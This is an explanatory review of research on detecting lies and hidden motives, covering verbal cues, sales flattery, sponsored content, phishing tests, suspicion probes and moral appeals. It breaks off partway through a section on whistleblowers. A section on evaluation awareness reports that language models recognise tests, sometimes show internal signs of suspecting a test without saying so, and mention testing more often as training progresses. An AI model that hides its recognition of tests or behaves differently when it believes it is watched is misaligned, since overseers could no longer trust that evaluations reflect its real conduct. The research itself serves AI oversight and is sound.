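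In an early study, researchers interviewed ferry passengers who had been told to lie or tell the truth about their travel plans, and found that truth-tellers gave more specific times. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* closely copied the study's setting, questions, coding and analysis, and found no difference. The replication had a less than ideal 77% chance of detecting the effect, but a further analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no effect.

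Coding also leaves researchers a lot of freedom. They must decide what counts as one detail, which details to include and how to combine them, and someone who tries several versions is likely to find one that works by luck. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) warns that this flexibility can lead to false positives. It examines the cue known as complications, which are details that make a story more involved than it needs to be, such as a missed bus.

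Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, proposed the much simpler method of judging an account only by how detailed it is. Judges who were free to use any cue performed at chance, but they could tell lies from truths when told to use only detail. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, checked two of the nine studies and confirmed the accuracy result for Study 9 but not for Study 8.

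The number of details is a reasonable cue to pick. Levine, a persistent critic of cue research, says it is probably the best documented cue, with liars giving fewer details on average. But the average is hard to apply to one person, because a talkative liar may give more details than a quiet truthful person.

Computers can combine more features than a human judge can keep in mind. In one comparison that Loconte and colleagues report, untrained judges reading interview transcripts were 55% accurate and experts 59%. Machine-learning programs reached 69% with features drawn from theory and 77% with features learned from the data. Across studies, the accuracy of such programs ranges from about 60% to 90%, and it often falls when they are applied to statements about a new subject.

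### Judging from motive and context

The methods described so far all rely on traces of lying in what a person says or does. A listener can also consider whether the person has a reason to lie. Bond and DePaulo point out that most experiments prevent this by hiding the speakers' motives from the judges and instructing people to lie whether or not they would have chosen to.

People lie mostly when the truth is inconvenient. In three experiments (Levine, Kim and Hamel, 2010), between 98.5% and 100% of participants were honest when honesty served their purposes. When the truth caused them a problem in otherwise similar situations, 60% to 64% deceived. Levine, Kim and Blair (2010) studied how judges use motives, using recordings of people who confessed to cheating or denied it. Judges tended to believe confessions and doubt denials, whether or not they were true, because they could see why someone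 would falsely deny cheating but not why anyone would falsely admit to it. This habit helps judges catch cheaters who deny it, but also leads them to believe false confessions.

*Overlooking the Obvious*, by Bond and colleagues (2013), tested how well judges detect lies when they know the sender's incentive. When incentives determined who lied, judges who knew the incentive were almost always right. They did worse if they could also watch the sender, because some of them relied on the sender's misleading manner instead of the incentive.

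Knowing people's incentives can help a judge detect lies when they are free to choose whether to lie. In another experiment by Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, senders chose whether to record a true or a false video. 10% lied when both paid the same, and 81% lied when lying paid double. A judge who saw no videos but knew each sender's pay could believe everyone on equal pay and nobody on double pay. If the groups were the same size, she would be right about 86% of the time. The judges who watched videos in the earlier experiment were right 52% of the time.

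The advantage almost disappears when the senders must also convince someone. In that version, 6% lied when the pay was equal, and only 33% lied when a successful lie paid double. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia think senders told the truth because they overestimated how convincing it would be. A motive to lie is good evidence of lying only if most people with that motive act on it. Here most did not, so the judge's best policy is to believe everyone in both groups, which means she catches no lies.

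### Would higher stakes give liars away?

Critics have long objected that laboratory lies are trivial, because a student who invents a news story for $10 has nothing to lose, unlike a murderer who begs on television for his wife's return and risks prison. Markey and colleagues give several reasons to expect clearer cues when the stakes are high, one being that these situations bring strong emotions, which are hard to fake. If the cues are clearer, people could do better than 54% at detecting high-stakes lies.

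The best-known evidence for this view comes from ten Brinke and Porter (2012), in *Cry Me a River*. They collected footage of 78 people pleading for the return of a missing relative, about half of whom had killed the person, and coded 74,731 video frames. A combination of a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language such as "maybe" separated liars from honest relatives with 90% accuracy. *High Stakes Lies*, another study of public appeals, classified 78% of cases correctly. Honest relatives in that study expressed more hope of finding the person alive and avoided brutal language.

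The 90% result did not replicate on new cases. Ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) tested the same cues in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. Some individual cues appeared again and others didn't. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the behaviours did no better than chance overall at telling honest appeals from deceptive ones.

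One would expect this if the first analysis had partly fitted chance features of its 78 cases. Levine says cue research in general has the same problem, with too many models tuned to one set of data and too few tests on another. The 78% figure also calls for caution until someone tests those cues on new appeals.

Coders who examine video frame by frame also find cues that people miss while watching. In experiments that varied motivation directly, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when senders were motivated. Across the whole literature, though, accuracy was 53.9% with motivated senders and 53.4% with unmotivated ones. These comparisons can't settle whether high-stakes lies are easier to detect, because a laboratory prize involves much lower stakes than a murder charge. But Bond and DePaulo also report that detection rates for high-stakes lies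 fall within a few points of 50%. Strong emotion may be part of the problem, because an innocent relative on television is frightened and distressed too.

### Speakers who say only true things

These experiments test whether a statement is false or whether someone is hiding an act such as cheating or theft, so the neighbour with the undisclosed $100 would pass. She can recount in reverse order how she got the card, because she remembers it. Her remarks about cashback are detailed and checkable. An interviewer who had seen the bank's referral records could catch her in a contradiction only if she denied being paid.

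A direct question could change that. If the listener asks whether the neighbour gets anything from a sign-up, she may still mislead with true statements, but if she lies, there is at least a lie that these methods could try to detect. The listener has to think of the question first, though. Judging from motive would work best, but a listener who knows about the $100 already knows what the neighbour was hiding.

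## Hidden selling and persuasion motives in experiments and workplace tests

A shop assistant who says a jacket suits you may well believe it and still say it only to make a sale. Marketing researchers study such remarks by varying what the speaker seems to want and recording how customers respond. Employers run much larger tests by sending their staff fake phishing emails without telling them which messages are tests.

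### Flattery before and after the sale

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether customers think about a salesperson's motives depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. To vary the first, they had the salesperson compliment the customer either before she decided, when flattery was an obvious way to encourage the sale, or after she had paid, when it could no longer do so. To vary attention, they compared people in the customer's position, who were busy dealing with the salesperson, with observers who were free to think about his motives.

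When the flattery came before the purchase, both busy customers and observers took the selling motive into account. When it came afterwards, busy customers were less likely to do so, and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* reports that reminding busy customers of persuaders' motives made them more suspicious, even when the reminder had nothing to do with shops. General knowledge of sales tactics didn't have this effect. So knowing sales tactics may not be enough if the listener isn't thinking about what the speaker wants.

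The two groups disagreed about a compliment paid after the sale, when the salesperson had less to gain from it, so the observers may have been too suspicious rather than better at detecting hidden motives. Main, Dahl and Darke interpret suspicion of late compliments in roughly the same way in *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007). Across four experiments, shoppers reacted to flattery more negatively than the situation warranted, which the researchers call the sinister attribution error.

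Main's thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (2004), had found the same pattern. Participants who read about a purchase distrusted flattery even when it came after payment. Customers in a real shop were even less likely to distinguish early compliments from late ones, and responded only to whether the clerk had flattered them at all. In another field experiment, customers responded only slightly better when the clerk made a negative remark before the compliment, although this might be expected to make him look more honest. Darke's explanation, reported by Florida State University (2007), is that shoppers mistrust salespeople's flattery before they enter the store.

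These experiments show what makes people suspicious of a salesperson much better than they show whether the suspicion is correct. Judging that requires knowing what the salesperson actually wanted, and the timing of a compliment is a poor guide to it. A clerk who compliments a customer after she has paid may be friendly, or may want her to keep the jacket and come back next month.

### Does working in sales help?

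Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, ran four studies to test whether people who have worked in a shop recognise a sales pitch more easily. In the first, 84 passers-by at a business school tried chocolates at a stall. The man running it said he was either a consultant for the chocolate company or a student research assistant. People who had worked in sales stayed for an average of 3.7 minutes when he said he was a student and 2.8 when he said he was a consultant. People without sales experience stayed for about 3.1 minutes in both cases.

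Two later studies used a story about buying sunglasses or a hat, in which a clerk complimented the shopper before or after the purchase. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to deal with the clerk again.

| Participants | Flattered after paying | Flattered before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Students with sales experience | 4.37 | 3.51 |
| Students without sales experience | 3.53 | 3.57 |
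| Online participants with sales experience | 5.25 | 4.68 |
| Online participants without sales experience | 4.49 | 4.43 |

In both studies, former salespeople were warmer towards the clerk who had less to gain, while other participants treated both alike. Main and colleagues conclude that sales experience helps people detect ulterior motives accurately, but another of their measures suggests otherwise.

 

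The students also rated how much the clerk had tried to influence their purchase. The average was 5.6 when he flattered them before they paid and 4.1 when he did it afterwards, and sales experience made no reliable difference. So students without sales experience seem to have noticed the motive about as well as the others, but they were equally cool towards the clerk whether he flattered them before or after they paid.

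Main and colleagues think former salespeople can more easily see the clerk's side, and that a prompt can help others do the same. In the hat story, a sign in the shop invited some participants to imagine the clerk's day. Those without sales experience then preferred the clerk who flattered them after they paid, by 4.92 to 4.29. But the overall test of whether the sign's effect depended on both sales experience and the clerk's motive was not significant (*p* = .13). In the last study, 190 people had $5 to spend at a small stall. Those without sales experience spent $2.96 after a similar message, compared with $2.35 without one. The difference narrowly missed significance, and the clerk wasn't pushing a sale in either case, so the result provides little evidence about detection.

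### Suspicion without discrimination

A 2009 experiment on stock tips avoids the problem of ground truth because the researchers knew whether each adviser's goal was to give good advice about how to rank stocks or to persuade. The researchers also made some recipients suspicious of advisers' motives beforehand. This could have helped those recipients pick out the persuaders, or it could just have made them distrust every adviser.

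Like the misinformation games, the warning lowered participants' threshold for suspicion without improving their sensitivity. Suspicious participants took less advice from both kinds of adviser and were no better than the others at detecting which kind they had.

Whether this kind of general suspicion helps depends on how many advisers are honest. Suppose that following an honest tip earns $1, following a self-serving one loses $1, and 90 of 100 tips are honest. Someone who follows them all earns $80. If a warning makes her ignore half of each kind, she earns only $40. If only 10 of the 100 tips were honest, the same warning would cut her losses from $80 to $40.

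In the stock experiment, the persuaders expressed more confidence than the honest advisers in the rankings they gave as advice, but not in the rankings they made privately. This extra confidence could have alerted listeners to the persuaders' motives, but listeners couldn't see the private rankings, and a confident adviser may simply know more. In the researchers' analysis, the extra confidence accounted for the advisers' influence, so it was apparently what persuaded the listeners.

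### Seeing manipulation where there is none

Some people are more inclined than others to see manipulation. In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Chen and colleagues (2026) link this to how strongly people want to make sense of the world. In most of their studies, participants read eight short descriptions of marketing tactics and judged how well each worked. Some tactics were valid and others were dubious, meaning they involved no real persuasion.

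People with a stronger drive to make sense of things believed more in both valid and dubious tactics. In pooled results from 1,333 participants, the drive predicted belief in dubious tactics (*b* = 0.41) nearly as well as belief in valid ones (*b* = 0.48). The result for dubious tactics is less secure, though. In a poster that lists the results separately, Khon and colleagues report that the relationship was statistically significant in only two of six tests for dubious tactics, compared with all six for valid ones.

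Ability had a different effect from motivation. Participants in one study took either a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes or a standard test of abstract reasoning. Higher scorers on either test believed less in the dubious tactics but just as much in the valid ones, so they seem to have been better at telling the two apart. However, the effects were close to the usual cut-off for significance (*p* = .026 and *p* = .050), and believing that a tactic works on shoppers is different from noticing it in a conversation.

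### Noticing a motive and trusting the speaker anyway

*Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* (Solis-Moreira, 2020) describes three studies in which Grillo and Pizzutti separated detecting an ulterior motive from trusting the speaker. In the first, conducted after Brazil's 2018 presidential election, participants gave their views on the new president's economic policy and then read an economist's praise of it. Some also learned that the economist wanted a government job. Among them, those who already liked the policy still trusted him, while those who disliked it trusted him less.

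The second study tests detection more directly, because participants weren't told the motive. They played customers while a salesperson tried to sell them a Lenovo laptop, and were more likely to spot his ulterior motive when he said nothing negative about the laptop. Participants who liked Lenovo were as able to notice the signs as those who didn't, but trusted the salesperson more after noticing them. A one-sided pitch is a useful clue, although a salesperson can disguise one by admitting a minor fault in the product.

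Grillo and Pizzutti explain the result by arguing that people protect their view of themselves. If someone with an obvious agenda attacks your opinion, you can easily dismiss him because of it, but if he agrees with you, doubting him means doubting yourself a little. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Someone who already has good reasons to like the laptop can reasonably find a salesperson's praise of it more believable, regardless of the salesperson's commission.

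Low trust is a poor measure of whether people have noticed a motive. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, notes that most studies find persuasion knowledge makes people less favourable to what marketers do, but that the findings vary considerably. A researcher who measures only trust would miss every listener who recognised the motive and didn't mind.

### Advertisements that look like news

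An advertiser can hide a selling motive by making an advertisement look like a news report, since readers expect a reporter to have no stake in the product. Rao studied advertisements of this kind that made deceptive claims. In an interview with Nguyen and Bhattacharjy (2022), in *Is Acai Your Next Miracle Weight Loss Berry*, she says the fake news reports brought many more new visitors to the seller's site than regular advertisements did.

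Her results measure behaviour in a real market, so they are more convincing than ratings of an imaginary purchase, but they don't show how many visitors mistook the advertisement for journalism. Some may have recognised it as an advertisement and been curious about the berries anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to ask readers of both the advertisements and genuine news what they thought they were reading.

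Labels such as "sponsored" reveal the motive directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 data sets from 61 papers and found that disclosure worsened attitudes towards the brand and made the content less credible. This fits Oktar and colleagues' experiments, in which people discounted advice once they knew about the bonus. But a label can't help readers who don't see it, and the same problem arises with advertising inside chatbot answers.

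Unlike the warning in the stock experiment, a label appears only on paid messages. A reader who trusts labelled articles less and the others as much as before is discriminating well, even if she could never have spotted the advertisements herself. A general warning that some articles are advertisements gives her no way to tell which ones. It may still protect her, because she will believe fewer of the advertisements, but she will also believe less of the news. Labelling can also mislead readers if they take a missing label as proof that nobody paid.

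### Fake phishing emails at work

Phishing emails usually rely on a false pretext. For example, a sender who wants the reader's password might disguise the email as a notice from human resources. Many employers send harmless imitations to see who clicks. Unlike many laboratory experiments, these tests include no question that could itself make people suspicious.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran ten of these campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. According to SC Magazine UK's *Research*, 56% of employees clicked on at least one malicious link, and one person fell for all ten emails.

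Click rates varied widely with the email's cover story. HR Dive reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed link to a vacation policy update. This may be because a password request resembles the phishing people have heard about, while a change to their holidays seems routine and is something they want to read about. A single click rate is therefore a poor measure of a workforce's vulnerability, since the employer could have got a much higher or lower figure by choosing another email.

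The totals suggest that employees differ from each other as well. If everyone had the same 7.9% chance of clicking on each of the ten emails, then 56% would click at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.079)¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

The table compares the reported figures with what would follow from that assumption.

| Number of emails an employee fell for | Reported | Expected if everyone were equally likely to click |
|---|---|---|
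| At least one | 56% | 56% |
| At least two | more than 25% | 18% |
| At least three | nearly 10% | 4% |

Repeat failures were more common than they would be if everyone were equally vulnerable. This contrasts with the lie-detection experiments, where accuracy varied little between groups of judges. But the people who clicked repeatedly weren't necessarily worse at noticing deception, because they may have opened more of their email.

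Clicks measure resistance, with the same weaknesses as purchases. The 98% who didn't click the Outlook link can't all have seen through it. Some probably never opened the email, and others may have meant to deal with it later. Reporting an email to the security team is better evidence that someone noticed something, though suspicious people may also just delete it.

### What phishing training changes

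Ho and colleagues tested two common kinds of training: the annual cybersecurity course and embedded training, which employees receive when they fall for a simulated phishing email. They concluded that both offer limited value. In *Phishing Training Falls Short*, Witts gives the reduction in phishing rates as 1.7%. Even if that means percentage points, it is much smaller than the 29-point gap between the Outlook email and the vacation email.

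This is stronger evidence than most workplace programmes can provide, because the trial was randomised. An employer who trains everyone and watches the click rate fall can't easily tell whether the training worked or the later emails were less tempting. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), for example, researchers sent more than 13,000 simulated emails over 12 months, starting with a round in January before any mandatory training. They never sent anyone the same template twice. This kept the tests unpredictable, but it also meant that each employee's later results came from different cover stories, which can affect click rates far more than training does.

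Smaller experiments have been more encouraging. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and staff at a university. One group learned rules for spotting phishing, another received mindfulness-based training, and a third received neither. Ten days later, the researchers sent an email asking for university passwords. The mindfulness group was less likely to fall for it than the other two. A habit of pausing before acting on a request may carry over to new cover stories better than a list of warning signs does. But a test with one email after ten days is weak evidence for preferring mindfulness training, given what Ho and colleagues found with ten emails over eight months.

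Even a large drop in clicks could mean only that employees had become wary of all links, so an employer would also need to count the genuine emails that staff ignore or report by mistake.

Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations rely more on technical protection, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that only work on the correct website. These password managers don't fill in the password on a fake login page, so they can protect an employee who believes the email.

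## What participants and language models guess about research cover stories

Psychologists often invent cover stories for their experiments, so they know what the stories hide. In one experiment, 624 students thought they were being tested on how well they could read other people. They answered questions about two strangers, and an experimenter then told some students that they had scored 90% and others 30%. The scores were fake and were meant to put the students in a good or bad mood.

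Researchers in several disciplines use the word "deception" for false statements like these, but not for withholding a hypothesis. The experimenter conceals an aim in both cases, so both kinds of study offer evidence on how often people guess concealed aims.

### How a suspicion probe works

After using a cover story, an experimenter usually asks a series of questions, called a suspicion probe, to find out whether the participant guessed the study's real purpose. The probe often begins with an open question about what the study was for. The experimenter may then ask whether anything seemed strange, whether the participant doubted the feedback, and finally whether the participant had already heard about the study. The direct questions come late so that they don't make the participant suspicious. The experimenter explains the truth only after the last answer, in a step called debriefing.

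In a survey of 77 social psychologists who had deceived participants, all but two said they use a probe. Fifty-five percent described a gradual sequence like this one, while 13% ask only what the study seemed to be about. Based on the answers, 58% discard data from participants who were fully aware of the deception or the study's purpose, but only 8% discard data for suspicion alone.

The timing of the probe matters because people are more likely to claim they saw through a trick once they know about it. In the experiment with the fake scores, raters judged on a scale from 1 to 5 how much awareness each student's answers revealed. The average was 1.78 before the debriefing and 2.32 after it. Some students may have finally admitted a suspicion, and others may have claimed one to avoid looking gullible.

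### Participants who knew and didn't say so

Participants who report no suspicion may still have had some. To find out how many suspicions a probe misses, researchers have told participants about the deception in advance. In the experiment with the fake scores, someone working for the researchers posed as a fellow student and met 313 of the students in the hallway. He told them that he had done the study a couple of weeks earlier, that the feedback was false and that the researchers were trying to manipulate people's moods.

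Informed students scored only 0.24 standard deviations higher than the others on the awareness probe. That matches the sensitivity of the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, so the probe separated informed students from the others about as poorly as people separate lies from truths.

Participants are even less willing to admit that someone told them about a study. In two earlier experiments with the same kind of informant, 1 of 81 participants and 1 of 16 admitted it. In a third experiment, between 30% and 80% lied about it, more often when an experimenter asked in person than on a questionnaire.

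A better probe helps somewhat. In a follow-up with 139 students, the cover story concerned personality and writing style, and the deception was a false prediction that the student would be alone later in life. The researchers stressed how much the study depended on honest answers, kept the experimenter out of the room and made everyone spend at least five minutes on the questions. They also offered half the students extra course credit for naming the purpose. Even so, only 36 of the 69 informed students showed clear awareness.

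Students offered the credit were more likely to name the study's purpose but less likely to admit that someone had told them about the study, perhaps because they feared losing the reward. When the researchers asked another 456 students what would influence whether they spoke up, 44% mentioned worry about ruining the study and 39% mentioned worry about losing their credit or payment. These students thought they would be least likely to share a suspicion if nobody asked, and most likely on a computer questionnaire.

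Some of the 33 informed students who didn't show clear awareness may not have listened to the informant or believed him, rather than hiding what they knew. The experiments therefore show that when participants report no suspicion on being probed, this is only weak evidence that they had none. They don't show how many students deliberately hid what they knew.

### Choosing the hypothesis from a list

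Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, measured guessing with a method that embarrassment is less likely to affect. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and then asked participants to pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer an outlet friendly to their own party.

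Among people told nothing about the purpose, 33% picked it correctly from a list. Choosing at random would produce about 15%, so if everyone who didn't know picked at random, only about a fifth knew. That is low, given that the surveys made little effort to disguise what they were testing and that recognising the right answer in a list is easier than thinking of it.

Mummolo and Peterson told other participants the hypothesis outright before the experiment. In the surveys that varied only this information, it raised the share of correct answers by 10 to 22 percentage points, so even after reading the hypothesis minutes earlier, many people couldn't pick it out. They had no obvious reason to hide what they knew, so inattention may also explain why some participants in the probe studies said nothing.

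### What people do with a good guess

Researchers discard data from participants who guess a study's purpose because they fear that these participants will try to help confirm the hypothesis. Nichols and Maner (2008), in *The good-subject effect*, had an informant tell 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before a laboratory task. Participants tended to respond in ways that confirmed it, though this depended partly on their attitudes towards the experiment or the experimenter. When probed, none admitted that they had known the hypothesis.

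Online experiments have mostly found no such effect. Mummolo and Peterson compared each experiment's effect on people who knew the hypothesis with its effect on people who didn't. If people who knew the hypothesis tried to confirm it, the news outlet's politics should have influenced them more, but the results were much the same in both groups. Offering $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis raised one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, but made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company.

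*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a similar result for a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an attempt to change attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what people believed about the study, but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

The difference may come from the setting. Nichols and Maner's participants were in a laboratory, and Mummolo and Peterson point out that the cues that lead people to help usually come from direct contact with a researcher. Online surveys don't involve that contact. Participants in the online studies may also have paid too little attention to act on the information.

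These experiments mostly concern hypotheses rather than attempts to persuade the participant. *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior* (Ji, 2026) comes closer to studying persuasion. In it, 531 people saw messages about the risk of prediabetes. Some learned that the study's real purpose was to persuade, some received a false account of its purpose, and others received no account.

People who knew about the persuasive purpose reported a stronger intention to look for information about prediabetes, but they were no more likely to look for it. Ji traced the stronger intentions to participants' belief that they knew the hypothesis. That belief also weakened the link between what people said they would do and what they chose. If the study had measured only intentions, revealing a persuasive aim would have seemed to make a message more persuasive.

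### Can language models tell a test from ordinary use?

Developers and outside researchers also use cover stories on language models. For instance, a tester may write a message from a fictional customer to learn how a model treats customers. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used, is the closest parallel in language model research to a participant guessing that a study isn't what it seems.

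In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools such as a code editor.

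These scores are AUROC values (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms). The AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review of lie detection would score about 0.57, assuming their ratings of lies and truths form two bell curves of equal width. But recognising a test is much easier than detecting a lie, because many benchmark questions look like exam questions.

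Li and colleagues updated the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. They wrote or adapted 20 questions, such as whether a conversation came from a genuine need or was constructed to probe the model, and chose up to five that worked best for each model. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored best. None of the 12 came out after March 2026, so current models may well do better.

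### Hits and false alarms

A model can have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms. On some of the benchmarks, three leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions and answered "test" about half the time. The models and questions differed between the two, so these figures aren't a matched hit rate and false-alarm rate, but they suggest that models suspect a test very readily when asked. If only 1% of conversations were tests, a model with those two rates would be right less than 2% of the time when it answered "test".

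The question itself may cause some of the suspicion, as it does with people. AUROC corrects for this if the question makes every transcript seem more test-like by the same amount. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the question could affect ambiguous conversations more than obvious ones.

The wording of the question can even reverse a model's answer. On sets of software and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered "a benchmark" when asked where the conversation came from. But when asked whether the motive was to get something done or to measure performance, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time. In one office task, the instructions said that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real workplaces also review people's work.

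Models also rely on clues that have nothing to do with the requester's purpose. All six judge models rated real coding sessions as less test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. Li and colleagues then cut conversations down to the user's opening request and had each judge write its own reply. This time, the judges rated the requests sent to Opus 4.5 as the most test-like. The style of Opus 4.5's replies had apparently made the original sessions seem genuine.

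### What models write when nobody asks

Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has established. The experiments with planted informants are a reason to be cautious about assuming the same of people.

Many models rarely mention being tested when they aren't asked about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six openly available models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, three times each, and had GPT-5.4 look for signs of awareness in the outputs. The model with the most signs showed them in only 6.1% of its outputs, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous. No model showed explicit awareness, or adapted its answer to the test, in more than 0.2% of its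 outputs.

Heidari and colleagues also used a linear probe, a simple formula that classifies text using the numbers a model computes while processing it. At each model's best layer, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't prove that the models had unspoken suspicions, because honesty tests and everyday chats differ in many other ways. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were also barely more likely than others to lead a model to mention testing.

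But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal numbers towards the "test" side, the models they tried this on mentioned testing more often. The internal distinction can therefore influence what a model writes, even though it usually doesn't show up in the text.

Other models mention being tested more often. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs on certain scenarios. They also report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic, which makes both models, describes the rate for its later Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than for earlier models. The measurements for Claude Opus 4.8 conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi notes that one set of Anthropic's data shows the model mentioning tests more often than other recent models, while data from an automated auditing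 tool show it doing so less often.

A model can also show internal signs of suspecting a test in turns where it doesn't mention one, and vice versa. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs without any mention of testing in 6.5% of individual turns in behavioural tests, a mention without internal signs in 0.8%, and both together in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear. Someone reading only the output would have missed most of the turns with internal signs, and the internal measure missed most of the turns in which the model mentioned a test.

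To check such measures, researchers need an independent way to know when a model is aware of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model designed to add a meaningless marker to its answer whenever it detects a test, without mentioning the test in words. Much like the students who heard the secret in the hallway, it lets researchers see which measures detect unstated awareness.

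### Recognising a test is not recognising persuasion

Many tests are recognizable as tests because they contain features that a careful manipulator would remove, such as a grading notice. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests more realistic. Human raters scored how aware Claude Opus 4.8 seemed of being tested, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.53 in the original tests and 0.20 in the more realistic ones. The samples were tiny (16 and 9 transcripts), but the drop is what one would expect if awareness depends heavily on clumsy details.

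A tester also usually wants to measure a model, not to change its conclusions. A model can recognise that a maths problem comes from a benchmark without learning anything about how to spot a dishonest request. If a real user lies about why he wants something, the correct label is still "real use", so a model can label the request correctly and still believe the lie.

The collection that Li and colleagues used has a mild version of this problem. Its real conversations include 20 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. A model that suspected these people of probing it would be right, but if it therefore answered "test", the benchmark would count that answer as a false alarm.

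## Moral appeals and the motives people and language models see behind them

A neighbour recommending a credit card could mention that the card donates to the local school. Her listener might think she is public-spirited and stop wondering what she gets out of it, or he might wonder why she is bringing up the school. Experiments have found both reactions, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether the listener can already see how the speaker benefits.

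### Good causes that also pay

Earlier research had suggested that people think less of a company if they believe it does good for its own benefit. In *When Is Honesty The Best Policy?*, Grier and Forehand proposed that people object only when this selfish motive doesn't match the company's stated ones. They surveyed 160 students who, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception*, perceived deception only when they learned about a company's altruistic goals but not its profit-seeking ones. The students thought least of a company that claimed purely public-spirited motives when its own benefit was obvious.

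If the neighbour's bonus is likely to be discovered, she would probably do better to disclose both the school's donation and her own $100. But the students could see what the company had left out, an advantage her listener lacks, and still not all of them were sensitive to the omission. When a speaker's benefit is hidden, listeners see nothing that conflicts with the moral appeal. A speaker may also admit to a small benefit as a tactic while hiding a larger one.

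Across four experiments in *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) found that people judged efforts that brought both charitable and personal benefits more harshly than similar efforts that did nothing for charity. In the first experiment, as Time describes it, a man who hopes to impress a woman offers to volunteer at her workplace. Some participants read that she worked in a coffee shop, others that she worked at a homeless shelter, and a third group read both versions. Newman and Cain report that the harsher judgments didn't seem to arise because people expected the personal gain to come at the charity's expense.

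The effect is fairly easy to remove. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are 'Tainted' by Personal Gain* describes another experiment, in which participants rated the clothing company Gap poorly after a reminder that it kept half the profits from a charitable campaign. Those who also had to consider that Gap could have donated nothing rated it more highly.

Newman and Cain's participants knew about the personal benefit, so the experiments measure how much appealing to a good cause harms a speaker's image once people know she gains from it. They don't measure how often a good cause hides that gain. The penalty may even encourage speakers to hide their gain, because a neighbour who openly mentions both the school and the bonus could come across worse than one who mentions only the bonus.

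### Condemning others and claiming to be a victim

Moral language can hide a speaker's motives well when nothing else reveals them. In 2017, Jordan and colleagues found that people see someone who condemns a behaviour as less likely to engage in it. Condemnation was even more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. People will therefore tend to believe that a manager who complains about colleagues padding their expenses is honest about his own, even if he hasn't mentioned them.

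If a manager condemns padding expenses and turns out to pad his own, people judge him more harshly than someone who directly lied about doing it. But Jordan and colleagues found that people don't react this way to hypocrites who admit that they do what they condemn. They concluded that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal, rather than for failing to live up to their values. People can only hold that signal against the manager once someone checks his expenses.

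In 2021, Ok and colleagues studied people who present themselves as both virtuous and victims. They found that doing so can persuade others to give them help or money without getting anything in return. People with more manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic traits presented themselves this way more often, and people who did it often were more willing to lie for a bonus. These are average tendencies, and many people who say that someone has wronged them are telling the truth. The research doesn't establish whether listeners can tell a sincere claim from a manipulative one.

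### What people and models think of a whistleblower

Research on whistleblowers examines which motives people infer when none are stated. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story from earlier psychological research, so the models' responses can be compared directly with the human ratings from that research.

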